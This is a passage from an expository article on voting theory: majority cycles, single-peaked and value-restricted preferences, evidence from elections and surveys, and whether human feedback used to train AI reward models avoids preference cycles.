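| 3 | C | B | A |

C is never ranked in the middle. When preferences are group-separable, every set of three alternatives has one that is never in the middle, because the set splits into one alternative and a pair, and the lone alternative must come first or last. With an odd number of voters, a majority vote at each split gives the majority ranking. Here, two of the three annotators want an answer and two of the three prefer the short one, so the majority ranking is B, A, C.

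The pattern depends on annotators treating the large question as decisive. Annotator 1 might instead think that a refusal is worse than a good detailed answer but better than a short one that leaves out the legal risks. Annotator 1 would then rank the responses A, C, B, which completes the backward trio with the other two rankings. Majorities would prefer A to C, C to B and B to A.

### Near-consensus

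People may also agree on most comparisons. The usual measure of disagreement is the swap distance. *Outer Diversity of Structured Domains* (Faliszewski, Sornat and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the number of pairs that two rankings order differently. This equals the fewest swaps of adjacent options needed to turn one ranking into the other. For example, ABC is one swap from BAC and three from CBA.

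Annotators who follow a detailed rubric for factual questions might produce rankings like these:

| Annotator | Best | Middle | Worst | Swaps from A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C | 0 |
| 2 | B | A | C | 1 |
| 3 | A | C | B | 1 |

If every voter's ranking is within one swap of the same central ranking, value restriction holds, because any two rankings in a cyclic trio are two swaps apart. A limit of two swaps does not guarantee this, since the cyclic trio ABC, BCA and CAB lies entirely within two swaps of ABC.

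However, no three alternatives can form a cycle if voters are on average no more than one swap from some central ranking. If A, B and C are any three alternatives in their central order, a cycle in which C beats A requires more than half the voters to prefer C to A. Each of those voters must also have reversed either A and B or B and C, making at least two swaps. A cycle in the other direction requires more than half the voters to reverse A and B, and more than half to reverse B and C. In both cases the average exceeds one swap. The bound is tight, because the cyclic profile of 50, 50 and one voters averages 102 swaps among 101 people when measured from ABC.

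This version of near-consensus allows a few people to hold any ranking, provided that most stay close to the central ranking. It becomes harder to satisfy as the number of alternatives grows, because voters may differ from the central ranking on an average of only one pair each, and ten alternatives already form 45 pairs.

The conditions that exclude rankings outright also become demanding. This table, most of whose figures come from Elkind and colleagues, gives the largest number of different rankings that can appear in one profile under each condition:

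| Alternatives | All rankings | Value restriction | Single-peaked or group-separable | Single-crossing | All within one swap of a centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 24 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 4 |
| 5 | 120 | 20 | 16 | 11 | 5 |
| 6 | 720 | 45 | 32 | 16 | 6 |

Value restriction allows more rankings than single-peakedness because different triples of alternatives can satisfy different ones of its three forms. In one set of nine rankings of A, B, C and D, for example, B is never worst among A, B and C or among A, B and D, and C is never best among A, C and D or among B, C and D. Even so, a value-restricted profile of six alternatives can contain at most 45 of the 720 possible rankings. If annotators rank many alternatives and their rankings vary, value restriction is only a little easier to satisfy than single-peakedness.

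### When opposed rankings cancel

Apart from the average number of swaps, the conditions so far concern which rankings occur, while others concern how many voters hold each one. Feld and Grofman (1986), in *Partial single-peakedness*, start from the fact that a voter who ranks A, B, C and a voter who ranks C, B, A take opposite sides in every contest, so removing both leaves every margin unchanged.

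After all such pairs have gone, at most three rankings of any three alternatives remain, one from each pair of opposites. In these two profiles of 101 voters, every one of the six rankings occurs, so value restriction fails:

| Ranking and its opposite | Voters in profile 1 | Remaining | Voters in profile 2 | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC and CBA | 30 and 10 | 20 for ABC | 30 and 10 | 20 for ABC |
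| BCA and ACB | 15 and 20 | 5 for ACB | 20 and 15 | 5 for BCA |
| CAB and BAC | 8 and 18 | 10 for BAC | 18 and 8 | 10 for CAB |

Neither profile has a majority cycle. In profile 1, A beats B by 58 to 43, B beats C by 63 to 38, and A beats C by 68 to 33. The rankings left after cancellation are ABC, ACB and BAC, which do not form a trio. They satisfy value restriction, even though the full profile does not. Regenwetter and Grofman (1998) call this condition net value restriction in *Choosing subsets*.

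In profile 2, the remaining rankings form the forward trio. But the 20 voters left for ABC outnumber the other 15 combined, which Regenwetter and Grofman call a net preference majority, so those 20 decide every contest. A beats B by 63 to 38, B beats C by 58 to 43, and A beats C by 53 to 48.

For strict rankings and an odd number of voters, the majority ranking is consistent if and only if every set of three alternatives meets one of these two conditions. If six of the ABC voters in profile 2 did not vote, 14 ABC voters would remain after cancellation, against 15 voters for the other two rankings combined. C would then beat A by 48 to 47, while A would still beat B and B would still beat C, so the majorities would form a cycle.

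Feld and Grofman conclude that majority voting can avoid cycles even when some voters hold troublesome rankings, as long as those rankings are outvoted. Suppose 10,000 voters rank three alternatives at random and another 500 all rank them A, B, C. The random voters' preferences largely cancel, typically leaving a margin of about 100 votes either way in each contest, so the 500 almost certainly determine the whole ranking. Feld and Grofman acknowledge that several organised groups with different axes could still produce a cycle.

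Opposite rankings also cancel in Borda scoring. If first place earns two points and second place earns one, a voter who ranks three alternatives ABC and a voter who ranks them CBA together give each alternative two points. So if some annotators favour long answers and equally many have exactly the opposite rankings, an idealised reward model would order the responses by everyone else's preferences.

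The exact result assumes strict rankings. Regenwetter, Marley and Grofman (2003), in *General concepts of value restriction and preference majority*, found that neither net condition is necessary once voters can have other kinds of preferences, such as rankings with ties. Net value restriction still keeps outright majorities consistent, but it no longer guarantees consistency when contests are tied.

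Conditions on how many voters hold each ranking are also harder to use in advance. A designer who knows what shapes people's opinions may be able to predict that nobody will rank a certain response last. Predicting that ABC voters will exceed CBA voters by 20 rather than 14 requires knowing something close to the election result. Elsholtz and List suggest that value restriction is probably the most general useful condition that depends only on which rankings occur, so anything weaker would have to take the numbers into account.

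## How often do people's rankings meet these conditions in elections and surveys?

Researchers who test real rankings almost never find a single axis that fits all of them, but in most large elections one candidate beats every other head to head.

### Tests of exact single-peakedness

Much of the evidence comes from PrefLib, a public library of real rankings. In *Recognizing Single-Peaked Preferences on an Arbitrary Graph*, Escoffier, Spanjaard and Tydrichová (2020) started with PrefLib's 315 files of complete rankings without ties. They excluded many files because these had only three or four candidates and a great many voters, or so few voters, typically four, that a pattern would mean little. None of the 25 usable files was single-peaked.

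Those 25 are a narrow sample of human opinion. Twenty come from figure skating competitions, where panels of seven or nine judges ranked 14 to 30 skaters. The other five are surveys, including one in which 5,000 people ranked ten kinds of sushi.

At least 14 of the skating panels do meet a weaker condition, single-peakedness on a tree, which allows the line of alternatives to branch. A ranking fits a tree if its top two, top three and so on always form a connected piece of the tree. With an odd number of voters, this condition still guarantees a Condorcet winner, but not a consistent majority order among the other alternatives. In two surveys about university courses, for example, every student put the same course first, so that course wins, but majorities could still form a cycle among the rest.

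Larger searches give the same result. Elkind and colleagues report that PrefLib contains no single-peaked profile of complete strict rankings. *Incomplete Preferences in Single-Peaked Electorates* tested 379 PrefLib profiles with ties against a weaker condition, that at least one way of breaking the ties makes the profile single-peaked. None of the profiles met it.

Boehmer and Schaar (2023), in *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections*, looked beyond PrefLib. They built 6,000 elections, each with 15 alternatives and 30 voters, mostly from sports results, music charts and statistical indicators. A "voter" might be one week's ranking of fighters or one measure of city life, so these are not people's stated preferences. They met the standard conditions at these rates:

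| Condition | Elections that meet it | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Single-peaked | 79 | 1.3% |
| Group-separable | about 100 | 1.6% |
| Single-crossing | about 140 | 2.3% |
| Value-restricted | 383 | 6.4% |

Even the 79 single-peaked elections have little to do with disagreement along a line. All but two come from slowly changing weekly rankings of martial arts fighters, and in 78 of them every voter has the same favourite.

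### Measuring the distance

A single ranking can keep a profile from being single-peaked, so researchers also measure how far a profile is from meeting the condition. *Computational Aspects of Nearly Single-Peaked Electorates* (2012) counts the fewest voters who must be removed to make the profile single-peaked. This suits a vote on a tax rate in which a few people judge the options by a different standard. Another measure counts the fewest alternatives that must be removed, which suits a list with one or two options that don't fit the common ordering. Both distances are 1 for Condorcet's three voters, because removing any one voter or any one alternative leaves a single-peaked profile.

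Most of Boehmer and Schaar's elections are far from single-peaked. Making the median election single-peaked requires removing about 23 of its 30 voters. Only about 15% of the elections become single-peaked after removing four or fewer of the 15 alternatives, and 44% require removing at least 11, even though removing 13 is always enough.

Real voters can fit an axis even less well. Boehmer and Schaar describe an earlier analysis of two sets of ballots from the 2002 Irish general election, each with nine candidates and more than 10,000 votes. In both, more than 95% of the voters would have to be removed for the remaining rankings to fit a single axis. The test is strict with nine candidates because an axis permits only 256 of the 362,880 possible rankings. A voter who follows the axis for the top five places and then ranks the rest arbitrarily will usually fail it.

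An electorate's distance from being single-peaked is also a poor guide to whether it has a cycle. The earlier electorate, with groups of 50, 50 and one voters, has a cycle even though removing one person would make it single-peaked. Most of Boehmer and Schaar's elections are far from single-peaked, yet 86% of the elections have a Condorcet winner.

### How often one option beats all the others

Todd and Volić (2026), in *BallotRank*, searched for Condorcet winners in three collections of elections and in polls from the Condorcet Internet Voting Service, a free site for ranked voting:

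| Source | Contests | With a Condorcet winner | Average options | Average voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian elections | 328 | 328 (100%) | 6 | 48,475 |
| US elections | 538 | 536 (99.6%) | 5 | 70,794 |
| Scottish council elections | 1,070 | 1,056 (98.7%) | 7 | 5,125 |
| Internet polls | 22,309 | 16,425 (73.6%) | 9 | 33 |

The averages for the internet polls cover only those with a winner.

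Random rankings often produce a Condorcet winner too, so these percentages need to be compared with the rate expected by chance. With seven alternatives and every ranking equally likely, a Condorcet winner exists at least 63% of the time, ignoring ties, according to a calculation cited in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015). The Scottish elections average seven candidates, so their rate of 98.7% is strong evidence that voters' opinions have some common structure, while the rate for internet polls is weak evidence of it.

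### Ties and cycles

A contest can lack a Condorcet winner without having a cycle. If two of four friends rank A, B, C and the other two rank B, A, C, then A and B tie and both beat C. Neither A nor B beats every rival, but the majority preferences don't form a cycle.

In Boehmer and Schaar's data, which shows how much ties matter in small electorates, ties account for more than half of the elections without a Condorcet winner. A Condorcet winner exists in 86% of elections, and another 8% have at least one option that ties with some rivals and loses to none. In the remaining 6%, every option loses to another, so there must be a cycle, because if we start from any option and keep moving to one that beats it, we eventually return to an option already visited.

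Todd and Volić do not separate ties from cycles among the 5,884 internet polls without a winner. Cycles therefore prevented a winner in at most 26.4% of the polls, and the true figure could be much lower. Even in Scotland, they mark two of the 14 exceptions as ties.

Both American exceptions are real cycles. In a 2021 Minneapolis council race with roughly 10,000 voters, Arab beat Gordon by 225 votes, Gordon beat Worlobah by 73, and Worlobah beat Arab by 15. If eight people who preferred Worlobah to Arab had preferred Arab instead, Arab would have beaten everyone. In a 2022 Oakland school board race, the narrowest of the three margins was 46 votes. *Paradoxical Oddities in Two Multiwinner Elections from Scotland* (2023) likewise finds that voting paradoxes tend to appear in especially close contests.

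### Why small polls lack winners more often

Ties are much more likely in small groups. If 32 people each choose between two options by a coin toss, they split evenly 14% of the time, while 5,000 people split evenly about 1% of the time. If each person instead has a 52% chance of preferring A, the group of 32 still ties nearly as often, but the group of 5,000 ties about 0.02% of the time.

The majority in a small group can also differ from the majority in the wider public by chance. If the wider public prefers A to B by 52 to 48, a random group of 33 will prefer B about four times in ten. For a group of 5,125, the average size of a Scottish electorate, the chance is about 1 in 500. A few such reversals can produce a majority cycle that doesn't exist in the wider public.

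Longer lists of alternatives also make a Condorcet winner less likely, because it must win more pairwise contests. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* reports a simulation in which 15 voters prefer options nearer to their own position. A Condorcet winner existed in 98% of cases with three alternatives but in only 59% with 50. The internet polls combine small groups with long lists, and Todd and Volić's totals do not separate the two effects.

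### Surveys of national electorates

Ranked ballots are rare in national politics, so *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox* (Barbaro and Kurella, 2025) uses surveys taken after 253 elections in 59 countries. Respondents rated up to nine parties or candidates on an 11-point scale from dislike to like. Barbaro and Kurella turned the ratings of 424,413 people into rankings, treating equal ratings as ties.

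All 212 parliamentary elections had a Condorcet winner. Of the 41 presidential elections, only Peru's in 2011 had a cycle instead, and it disappeared when the researchers weighted the responses to correct for under-represented voters. Cycles further down the ranking were also rare, with five among 8,099 sets of three parties or candidates.

A survey is a sample, so a different set of respondents might have produced a different result. To test this, Barbaro and Kurella drew 10,000 new samples of the same size from each survey's own respondents, allowing the same person to appear more than once. In 198 of the 212 parliamentary elections, none of the 10,000 samples contained a cycle that removed the winner.

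It is less certain who the winner is than that one exists. In the 2013 German survey, respondents preferred the Christian Democrats to the Social Democrats by 799 to 772, and about a quarter of the new samples reversed that result. But one of those two parties beat all the others in every sample, so the reversals changed the winner without creating a cycle.

In the 2017 Dutch survey, several margins were narrow. The centrist party D66 beat the conservative VVD by 342 to 327, and the VVD beat the green party GroenLinks by 376 to 368. If both results flipped while D66 stayed ahead of GroenLinks, there would be a cycle. Only about 5% of respondents held the one strict ranking that favors both flips, which puts GroenLinks first, the VVD second and D66 third.

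Whether the Dutch data has a Condorcet winner depends on the definition. Only 342 of the 938 respondents (36%) preferred D66 to the VVD. D66 is the Condorcet winner if people without a preference don't count, but not if a winner needs more than half of all respondents. Barbaro and Kurella cite a study of 196 parliamentary elections by Desai and Kalandrakis, who found that most had no strict Condorcet winner, although all had at least one weak winner.

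Older research is consistent with the surveys. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* quotes a review of 37 empirical studies from 1955 to 2009, which concluded that the paradox "probably is not a widespread phenomenon".

### Incomplete ballots and fitted axes

Many voters rank only a few candidates. *New fairness criteria for truncated ballots in multi-winner ranked-choice elections* (2024) notes that the Scottish ballots are heavily truncated in this way. *An Empirical Analysis of the Effect of Ballot Truncation* (2023) describes a common convention of treating all unranked candidates as tied for last.

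That convention can create a cycle. In the earlier example of five voters, the majorities formed a cycle because two voters ranked C first and tied A with B. If those two prefer B to A but wrote down only C, their full rankings would produce no cycle, and B would beat each rival by three to two. Truncation can also hide a cycle. If each of Condorcet's three voters names only a favourite, every contest is a tie. Barbaro and Kurella, who faced a similar choice with missing ratings, first placed unrated parties last and then tried giving each its median rating. Cycles were about as rare either way.

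The Scottish figures also need caution because most of them come from elections with several winners. *Monotonicity Anomalies in Scottish Local Government Elections* (2023) counts only 30 single-winner contests among 1,079, and *Can ranked-choice voting elect the least popular candidate?* (2026) warns that multiwinner ballots look fundamentally different from single-winner ones. In most of these wards, a Condorcet winner is the candidate who would have won every head-to-head contest on ballots that people cast to fill several seats.

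An axis that a computer finds after the vote is weak evidence that voters had it in mind. When Boehmer and Schaar's program first built axes for their single-peaked elections, the voters' favourites clustered towards one end. Boehmer and Schaar then changed how the program chose between equally good placements, and the favourites moved to the middle. This was possible because the rankings were so alike that many different axes fitted them.

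With three options, choosing the axis after seeing the rankings also guarantees that at least two thirds of voters with strict rankings will fit it. Each of these voters puts one option last, so at least one option is last for no more than a third of them. Placing that option in the middle makes everyone else's ranking single-peaked. In the Dutch survey, about 80% of respondents had single-peaked preferences over the three parties, which is about 13 percentage points above the two thirds that random rankings would give. Barbaro and Kurella have better evidence from the respondents' own placement of parties from left to right, which does not depend on the rankings. Across the surveys, people gave lower ratings to parties further from their own position, and they put centrist parties last less often than the parties on either side.

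### Why winners are common when exact structure is rare

As an electorate grows, its rankings become less likely to be exactly single-peaked but more likely to produce a majority winner. Suppose that one voter in 1,000 has a ranking that doesn't fit the axis. A panel of nine judges would be exactly single-peaked 99% of the time, but an electorate of 5,125 would be less than 1% of the time. That electorate would still contain only about five such voters, too few to change any contest that isn't almost tied. Consistent with this, Barbaro and Kurella find that large surveys contain virtually every possible ranking, and that the number of people who hold each one prevents cycles, as in net value restriction.

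Majority preferences can avoid cycles even when public opinion varies along more than one dimension. Barbaro and Kurella needed three dimensions to account for the ratings in 49% of the surveys and two in another 34%. McKelvey's theorem implies that majority preferences over a space of two or more dimensions usually contain cycles, but it assumes that someone can propose any point in that space. Voters in an election choose among a handful of parties, and the cycles in the space need not include any of them.

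## Does human feedback on AI responses meet them?

Nobody appears to have published a test of whether human rankings of AI responses are single-peaked or value-restricted, or a count of the majority cycles among them. Most preference data could not support such a test. Elections are only a limited guide, because a language model can give a practically unlimited number of responses to the same prompt.

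### What ordinary preference data can show

Many data sets hold only two responses per prompt, but a preference cycle needs at least three. Even three may not be enough to test for a cycle, according to *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a data set of preferences between long answers to questions. If a judge prefers B to both A and C, no verdict on A and C can complete a cycle.

Some developers collect more comparisons per prompt. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, quote OpenAI's account of asking a labeller to rank four to nine responses, which gives 6 to 36 comparisons. But these all come from one person's ranking, which cannot contain a cycle and is always single-peaked on some axis.

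A developer could instead have a different person label each pair. Suppose that 60% of annotators rank three responses A, B, C and the other 40% rank them C, B, A. These preferences are single-peaked, and A is the Condorcet winner. Compare them with a population divided equally among Condorcet's three rankings, whose majority preferences form a cycle. If one randomly chosen person labels each of the three pairs, the labels come out like this:

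| Result of the three labels | 60% ABC, 40% CBA | One third each ABC, BCA, CAB |
|---|---|---|
| A wins both its comparisons | 36% | 22% |
| B wins both | 24% | 22% |
| C wins both | 16% | 22% |
| The labels form a cycle | 24% | 33% |

The single-peaked population produces cyclic labels almost as often as the cyclic population does. Labelling each of the three pairs by coin toss would produce a cycle 25% of the time. So a cycle among single labels is very weak evidence of a cycle among majorities.

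More labels per pair would fix this but would not be enough to test single-peakedness. Halpern and colleagues note that most of the alignment methods they survey use only the share of people who prefer one response to another. These shares are enough to find a majority cycle, but single-peakedness depends on whole rankings. If half of one group ranks the responses A, B, C and half ranks them C, B, A, while in another group all six rankings are equally common, every pairwise comparison splits evenly in both groups. But the first group is single-peaked, and the second violates even value restriction.

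Developers may also remove cycles before training. The pipeline behind *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a family of reward models, treats cycles in the labels as inconsistencies. It corrects those labels or gives them less weight when they contradict a reward model checked against human-verified data. This is sensible if the cycles come from careless labelling, but it also removes cycles that reflect real disagreement.

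### Do cycles become inevitable as responses multiply?

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) make the strongest claim that human feedback must contain cycles, in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*. By their definition, a reward model captures majority preferences if it scores x above y whenever more than half of people prefer x to y. They prove that, if there are no ties, such a reward model exists if and only if the majority preferences contain no cycle.

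Scores can match majority preferences only if those preferences have no cycle, because, as noted earlier, scores cannot form one. Conversely, majority preferences without a cycle form a ranking, and any scores that descend in that order match them. This result applies to every method that gives each response a single number. However, it shows only that such scores exist, and Bradley-Terry training may not find them. It didn't in the earlier example of five annotators, whose Condorcet winner lost on Borda score.

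Liu and colleagues then ask how likely a cycle is. For three responses, they draw the shares of the six rankings at random and find a cycle about 6% of the time. For longer lists they use the Luce model, which gives each response a positive weight. An annotator picks a first choice at random, with probability proportional to weight, then picks a second choice the same way from the remaining responses, and so on. With weights of 3, 2 and 1 for A, B and C, the ranking A, B, C has probability 3/6 × 2/3 = 1/3, and the reverse ranking has probability 1/6 × 2/5 = 1/15.

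If the weights stay within fixed limits and at least three annotators rank n responses, Liu and colleagues prove that

P(at least one cycle) ≥ 1 − c₁e^(−c₂n)

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. The chance of a cycle therefore approaches certainty as responses multiply. They conclude that reward models will, with high probability, fail to represent human preferences.

A simple version of the argument shows why a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of responses grows. When three annotators rank at random, any three responses have a 1 in 18 chance of forming a cycle. Thirty responses can be split into ten separate sets of three, so the chance of at least one cycle is at least 1 − (17/18)^10, or 44%. With 300 responses, it is at least 99.7%.

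But the argument works only if every set of three responses has some chance of producing a cycle. If the number of annotators is odd and their preferences are all single-peaked on one axis, that chance is zero, however many responses are added along the axis. Single-peakedness rules out many rankings, whereas the Luce model gives every ranking a positive probability. Liu and colleagues therefore assume that preferences are not single-peaked, so their theorem is not evidence that real annotators' preferences lack this structure.

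The cycles in the Luce model also arise in the panel of annotators, not in the wider population. In that model, the chance that an annotator prefers A to B is A's weight divided by the sum of the two weights. This is the Bradley-Terry formula, with each reward equal to the logarithm of the weight. In a large population, majority preferences would therefore follow the weights without any cycle, and a Bradley-Terry reward model could represent them exactly. With weights of 3, 2 and 1, the chance of a cycle is 1 in 30 for a panel of three, but less than 1 in 1,000 for a panel of 101. If all the weights are equal, the population is tied on every pair, so any majority in a panel depends only on who happened to be on it.

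Liu and colleagues prove that a Condorcet winner becomes unlikely as the number of responses grows, even if nearly half the annotators hold arbitrary rankings, as long as the rest follow the Luce model. With three annotators who all follow it, quadrupling the number of responses roughly halves the chance of a winner. Their proof still requires a majority whose rankings have no structure beyond the model's weights.

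Their conclusion could be right for other reasons. An axis permits so few rankings of a long list that it would be surprising if everyone's rankings of a thousand responses fitted one. A cycle somewhere on such a long list is quite plausible, but it may not matter much. Liu and colleagues give an example with four responses:

| | Share preferring it to response 1 | To response 2 | To response 3 | To response 4 |
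|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response 1 | – | 51% | 46% | 47% |
| Response 2 | 49% | – | 51% | 48% |
| Response 3 | 54% | 49% | – | 49% |
| Response 4 | 53% | 52% | 51% | – |

Responses 1, 2 and 3 form a cycle, so no reward model can match every majority preference. But a majority prefers response 4 to each of them, and it has the highest average share, 52%, so an idealised reward model would rank it first. The cycle affects only the order of the responses below response 4.

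Liu and colleagues favour an alternative called Nash learning from human feedback, which works even when preferences contain cycles. It trains a model to do as well as possible in pairwise comparisons against any rival model, without first scoring each response. The solution always gives the Condorcet winner if one exists, and otherwise mixes several responses. For Condorcet's three voters, it gives each response one third of the time. The case for switching to this method because of cycles therefore depends on how often they prevent a Condorcet winner.

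### One label per pair

Xiao and colleagues, a group that overlaps with Liu's, ask why RLHF works well in practice even though its Borda-like scoring can fail to rank a Condorcet winner first. Their explanation is that developers usually pay for only one label per pair, because labelling is expensive. They prove that if exactly one person labels every pair of responses, reward modelling gives the highest score to any response that wins all its comparisons. If those labels also form a complete ranking, reward modelling recovers it.

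The proof relies on each comparison having only one label, which makes every share either 0% or 100%. A response's Borda score is then proportional to the number of comparisons it wins, so a response that wins all of them must come first.

In this theorem, however, the "majority" on each pair is one person's choice. The condition restricts only the data, so the population may have any preferences. In the earlier example where 60% rank A, B, C, response A is the Condorcet winner among annotators but wins both of its labelled comparisons only 36% of the time. In another 40% of cases, B or C wins both of its comparisons, and reward modelling recovers that response instead of A. In the remaining 24%, the labels form a cycle and all three responses receive equal scores.

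A real reward model also learns from many similar prompts. If it treats a hundred prompts as nearly the same, their single labels act like a hundred labels on one pair. The shares then fall between 0% and 100% again, and the Borda problem can return. Xiao and colleagues call RLHF's good behaviour under their condition "largely incidental".

They recommend that developers who do collect several labels per pair use the procedure mentioned earlier, which keeps only the majority's choice on each pair. Reward modelling then follows the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by the number of majority contests they win. They prove that this version always ranks a Condorcet winner first when it is given everyone's complete rankings.

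The Copeland variant changes which response wins when there is no cycle, but it cannot remove a cycle. In Condorcet's cycle of three responses, each wins one contest, so all three still receive equal scores. The variant also ignores margins, so a 51% majority counts as much as a 99% majority.

Xiao and colleagues say their main limitation is that they need many more annotators. If 60% of people prefer one response, the majority of three random annotators will prefer it 65% of the time, and the majority of 17 will prefer it 80% of the time. Reaching 95% takes about 65 annotators. Four responses form six pairs, so one prompt would need 390 labels, compared with six if one annotator labeled each pair.

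### Data in which many people judge the same responses

The data set closest to an election is *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), which OpenAI released in January 2026. About 1,000 participants from 19 countries each ranked four responses to each of up to 20 prompts on contested subjects. They also rated criteria for a good response and could write their own. On average, about 17 people contributed per prompt. A language model wrote the responses to reflect different viewpoints, so they probably vary more than ordinary samples from one model.

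The published analysis is mostly about the criteria, with little on the rankings. In a follow-up study, 982 people ranked three responses to each of up to 20 prompts from a set of 140. Participants preferred the response that scored higher on the criteria in a little over 60% of individual comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. The scores matched the crowd's overall order on about 75% of pairs, so they predicted the crowd better than they predicted individuals.

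This does not show whether majorities cycle, because Hitzig and colleagues built the crowd's order by averaging each response's position in people's rankings. This method, Borda scoring, produces an order even when majorities cycle.

Their criteria suggest one way single-peakedness could fail. On the question of whether a universal basic income would help the US economy, people rated criteria that included presenting arguments on each side and taking a clear, one-sided stance. Someone who dislikes evasive answers might rank a balanced answer last, below even a clear statement of the view they reject, although the balanced answer seems to belong in the middle of an axis from support to opposition. If some other people rank the supporting answer last and others rank the opposing answer last, no ordering of the three answers makes everyone's preferences single-peaked.

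Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, turned CoVal's rankings into 319 elections with four responses each. Participants could flag responses as unacceptable, and Dong and colleagues counted every unflagged response as approved. In 175 of the elections, at least one response had everyone's approval. In at least 52, more than half of the voters had flagged some response. The elections exclude prompts on which nobody flagged anything, so they may overstate how much people disagree.

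A response that nobody flags is not necessarily a Condorcet winner. Suppose all 17 voters approve of both A and B, but 12 of them prefer A. Dong and colleagues use a modified majority comparison that ignores preferences between two responses a voter approves of, so it treats A and B as tied. This suits their purpose of deciding what society should permit, but we can't use their results to estimate how often ordinary majority preferences cycle.

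Meta's Community Alignment data set, described in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026), is much larger, with 233,319 comparisons from annotators in five countries. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 sets of responses. These sets could support a test only if the comparisons reveal enough of each person's ranking.

The same team also surveyed 15,000 people, who each picked one favourite from four responses. Three were handwritten or hand-selected to represent two opposite values and a balance between them, such as religious tradition, secular reasoning and a mixture. The fourth was a language model's default answer. The first three form a ready-made axis with the balanced response in the middle, but any favourite is consistent with single-peaked preferences. Someone who picks the traditional answer would violate single-peakedness if they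 ranked the balanced one last of the three, but detecting this requires knowing their second choice.

Zhang and colleagues also show that agreement can depend on which responses people are shown. They sampled sets of four responses from 21 language models in the ordinary way, and 60–80% of the sets contained no response that favoured traditional values, or none that favoured economic and physical security over self-expression. Because annotators cannot disagree about responses they never see, a low rate of cycles in an ordinary data set could reflect a narrow choice of responses more than any structure in people's values.

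In *Hidden Consensus*, a smaller study from Malaysia, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 participants to mark responses as acceptable or unacceptable. Three participants judged three responses to each of 107 prompts. On 85 prompts (79%), at least two responses were each acceptable to a majority. They argue that training on a single winner would discard the other acceptable responses.

Participants accepted 65% of the responses they judged. If each verdict were independent, with a 65% chance of acceptance, about 80% of prompts would show the same pattern. The result shows that people often find several responses acceptable, but it is not evidence that they agree more than they would by chance.

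Votes of this kind can never form a majority cycle. Anyone who accepts both A and B, or neither, has no recorded preference between them, so A beats B exactly when more people accept A than B. The majority therefore ranks responses by how many people accept them, and such a ranking cannot contain a cycle. Limiting preferences to two levels is itself a domain restriction, but Chua and colleagues imposed it through their question. Participants might have ranked the acceptable responses if asked.

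### A test for four responses

CoVal's rankings would allow a more direct test. Four responses have 12 distinct axes, counting an axis and its reverse as one. A random ranking has a one in three chance of fitting any given axis, so the chance that 17 random raters all fit it is (1/3)^17. Some axis might fit by luck, so we multiply by the number of axes:

12 × (1/3)^17 ≈ 0.00000009

This is about one in ten million, which is an upper limit because some profiles fit several axes. Across a thousand prompts, the chance that random raters would produce even one exact fit is at most about one in 10,000.

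An exact fit would rule out random ranking but would not show that people disagree along a line, because seventeen people who rank the responses identically also fit an axis. The informative cases are prompts where raters have several different favourites and still fit, preferably on an axis the researcher named before looking at the rankings.

Failing the exact test would mean very little, because one careless rater can cause it. Suppose that 16 raters have rankings that fit only the axis A–B–C–D, and the seventeenth ranks at random without reading the responses. That ranking has a two in three chance of breaking the fit. If each rater had a 5% chance of answering at random, about 44% of prompts would fail even if every careful rater's ranking were single-peaked on that axis.

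A better measure is the largest number of raters who fit any one axis. With 17 raters, this number is always at least six, because each ranking fits four of the 12 axes. If rankings were random, the best axis would usually fit eight to ten raters, and it would fit 12 or more on at most about 2% of prompts. A researcher could count the CoVal prompts where the best axis fits at least 12 raters and compare that count with the number expected from random rankings.

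Value restriction also needs a random baseline. Seventeen raters who rank responses at random satisfy it on a given set of three responses about 0.9% of the time, so they satisfy it on all four sets at most that often. Random rankings could therefore meet the condition on up to about nine of a thousand prompts.

Counting majority cycles is simpler because it needs no axis. With 17 strict rankings there are no ties, and each prompt has only six pairwise contests to check. But even when an odd number of voters rank four responses at random, there is a Condorcet winner more than 80% of the time, so only a rate well above that would indicate structure in the preferences. A panel of 17 drawn from a population split 60–40 would also favor the less popular side one time in five, so some cycles would appear only because of who happened to take part.

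The rankings from CoVal's follow-up study would suit this purpose better. The study had 982 people, 140 prompts and up to 20 prompts per person, so it could have as many as 140 rankings per prompt. A panel of that size would identify the majority in a 60–40 split about 99% of the time.

### How many dimensions does feedback have?

If annotators disagreed about only one quality, single-peaked preferences would be plausible. With two qualities, majority cycles become possible, as in the earlier example with caution and detail. The number of qualities annotators disagree about is therefore indirect evidence about whether their feedback meets the conditions.

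Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025) report in *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* that 21 categories capture more than 89% of the variation in preferences across individuals. They began with 18,319 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users choose between two models' responses. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to suggest reasons for each choice, which produced 4,469 distinct reasons, and then to group these into 230 categories. They kept the 21 categories that appeared in at least 1% of the data.

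The 89% is the share of the 4,469 reasons that fall into those 21 categories. A claim about dimensions would require measuring how well 21 numbers per person predict that person's rankings, which the 89% does not do. In a check with 50 raters, people did find the suggested reasons plausible, selecting GPT-4o's reason for someone else's choice more than 70% of the time. But a plausible explanation of one choice is little evidence of how the same person would rank other responses.

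The categories also aren't necessarily separate dimensions of disagreement. Clarity appears in 48% of the comparisons, but if everybody prefers clearer responses, it makes people's rankings more alike. Thoroughness appears in 39% and conciseness in 15%, and these could be opposite ends of one dimension, length. So the 21 categories might reduce to a few dimensions of disagreement. But two would be enough for a cycle if responses to the same prompt differed on both.

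Fewer dimensions may also matter for any one prompt. Vodrahalli and colleagues find that users asking about computer science care mostly about accuracy, clarity, thoroughness and conciseness, and hardly at all about humour, which matters more in the arts. In the survey by Zhang and colleagues, people differed along two dimensions of values, but the three responses chosen for each prompt varied along only one. Preferences over those three could be single-peaked even though the same people's preferences over a wider set were not. When a model's responses are not chosen this way, they may differ in length, tone and political slant at once.

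### Models that can represent cycles

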